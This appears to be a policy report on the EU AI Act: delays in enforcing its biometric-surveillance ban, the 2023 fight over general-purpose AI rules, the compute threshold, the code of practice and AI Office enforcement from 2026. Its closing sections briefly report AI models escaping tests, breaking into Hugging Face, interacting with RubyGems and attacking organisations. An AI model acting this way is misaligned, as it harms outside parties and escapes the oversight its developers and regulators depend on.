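The ban on live RBI, with its exceptions, has applied since 2 February 2025, but its enforcement has lagged. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the rules for enforcing the Act's bans applied only from 2 August 2026, and governments were still designating the responsible authorities that May. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives an earlier date, 2 August 2025, when the Act's provisions on penalties took effect. Frankfurt's system therefore ran for about a year before the enforcement rules were fully in place. *Red Lines* also found that a year after the bans began to apply, no authority had announced any action under them.

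The safeguards for recorded footage in Article 26(10) do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, along with other rules for high-risk systems. The Council approved the Omnibus on 29 June 2026, and the final text is dated 8 July. The Omnibus leaves the ban on live RBI in force.

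Police forces will have even longer for systems already in service on 2 December 2027, which need not comply with the high-risk rules until 2 August 2030 unless their design changes significantly in the meantime. The 2030 deadline was already in the original Act, but because of the Omnibus it also covers systems that police introduce during the extra 16 months. Until the new rules apply, national law and the EU's directive on police data protection govern searches of recorded footage. The directive allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, but it does not require them to seek authorisation within 48 hours, as Article 26(10) does.

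## The dispute over general-purpose AI rules

Parliament kept more of what it wanted on general-purpose AI than on police cameras. The text the committees approved in February 2024 places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, although France, Germany and Italy had tried to replace such duties with a code of conduct. But Parliament had wanted all of these developers to assess and reduce risks, and the final Act requires this only of those with the most capable models.

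### What Parliament wanted and who resisted

The Commission's 2021 proposal came out before ChatGPT and had no specific rules for foundation models, so Parliament wrote its own. Under its 2023 position, anyone releasing such a model would first have had to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers would also have had to register their models in an EU database. Parliament also wanted developers of generative models, such as those that write text, to disclose that AI had produced the content, guard against illegal content and publish a summary of copyrighted training material. Open-source developers would have had to comply too.

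On 18 November 2023, less than three weeks before the last trilogue, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing this approach. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted a code of conduct under which developers would publish data sheets on their models, covering intended uses and the results of bias studies. Companies would face sanctions only after repeated breaches. The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation". The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that the commitments would have bound companies that signed up to them.

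Opponents of rules for general-purpose AI mainly argued that the risks come from how AI is used, not from the technology itself. The same language model can suggest recipes or rank job applicants, and the Act already had rules for ranking applicants. This is a good argument about harms that depend on the use, but a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model usually cannot see how the developer trained it. A flaw in the model may carry over to every product built on it, and the developer is best placed to find the flaw.

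The three governments also objected to introducing untested norms, according to Table.Media's *Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models* (2023). Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm analysis, attributed their position to pressure from domestic AI companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were two of the few European companies then developing foundation models.

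On 15 November, Benifei said that negotiators might break the deadlock by leaving the rules to a future AI body and implementing acts, but that he did not want to delegate them. On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the law would be a historic failure. The Commission meanwhile proposed a compromise with weaker rules overall and stricter ones for more powerful models, and the December deal kept the tiers.

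France withheld its support until shortly before Coreper approved the text on 2 February 2024. Reuters reported that day, citing a diplomatic official, that France had secured conditions that balanced transparency with business secrets and reduced the administrative burden on high-risk systems. Only the condition on business secrets directly concerns general-purpose models. The final text does protect trade secrets when developers share information about their models, but that does not prove that France was responsible for the wording.

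### The two tiers

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the duties of all developers ("providers") of general-purpose models. *Article 55* adds duties for models with systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread widely through products built on those models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control as examples.

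| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
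| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Adequate cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Inside Privacy (2024) lists adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, among the main duties in the text that the committees approved. Under that text, most developers were exempt from the risk assessments that Parliament had wanted from all of them. The duty to publish a summary became broader, however, because the summary must cover training content in general and not only copyrighted material.

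To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and information on its architecture and use. The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, because publishing a model's weights does not make it less dangerous.

### How the compute threshold works

A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities". Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

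A common rule of thumb for estimating the total number of operations used in training is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (the words or parts of words it was trained on). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With twice as many parameters and the same data, the total is 1.8 × 10^25, and the presumption applies.

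The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, so the duty can arise before training ends. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer can argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The argument must rest on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For instance, a developer might use test results to show that its model is far behind the most capable ones. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the upper tier.

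The Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in the upper tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of compute. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

Training compute is a rough measure of danger. A developer can calculate it before the model exists, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. But better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less compute, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than an older one above it. Cheaper hardware, meanwhile, brings more developers over the threshold each year. *Recital 111* of the Act therefore calls the threshold "initial" and says it should change over time. The version of the Act dated 27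 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus, still sets it at 10^25 floating-point operations.

### Critics on both sides

In March 2024, Van Sparrentak thought the duties were too weak because the Act requires testing only for models in the upper tier. The three governments had criticized the duties as too strict in November 2023. Hahn and Voss complained about the burdens that the Act as a whole placed on smaller companies.

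The rules partly address the concern about burdens. A small company that develops its own model usually stays below the threshold, and one that adapts somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The concern is more serious for a European company that wants to compete with the largest American developers, because it has to meet the upper tier's requirements with less money and fewer staff.

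No member of the two committees is known to have cited these rules as a reason for voting against the Act or abstaining on 13 February. The Pirates' statement does not mention them, and the remarks by Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss came a month later.

### The code of practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which companies may follow to show that they comply. In December 2024, a working group of MEPs co-chaired by Benifei found the first draft too weak in places. Stieffatre reported in *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice* that the group wanted the code to require an independent expert to assess systemic risks and how developers reduced them.

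The Commission published the final code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It partly met the MEPs' request by requiring signatories with upper-tier models to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The first list of signatories to the code, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies whose interests had featured in the 2023 dispute, both signed, which suggests that they found the code acceptable, though complying may still have been expensive.

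The Act provides for a code, which is partly what France, Germany and Italy had wanted. But a company that stays out of the code must still comply with the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. Under the three governments' plan, a company outside the code would have had no such statutory duties.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the rules in the first year, but since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order companies to reduce risks. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that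 the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented model theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. A company that ignores repeated requests risks a fine.

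OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude had also attacked three organisations during testing. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. By late November, it had also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

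In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

These events support some of the criticism that the rules were too weak. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May 2026, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. A duty to report incidents is of little use if the authorities depend on the company to tell them. Uuk describes an open letter in which three campaign groups, two MEPs and several researchers said that the most demanding duties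 rested on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results itself. Benifei thinks the legal powers are sufficient but told Soares that the AI Office needs more resources, expertise and political backing.

It is also disputed whether the Act covers models still in testing. The Commission says the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Article 55 supports this reading, since it covers risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. But the Act exempts research, and Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around putting products on the market. If the exemption covers the tests in which the models escaped, the Commission will find it harder to fine the companies over those tests. Withdrawing a model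 from sale would also do little about an incident involving a model the developer had never released.
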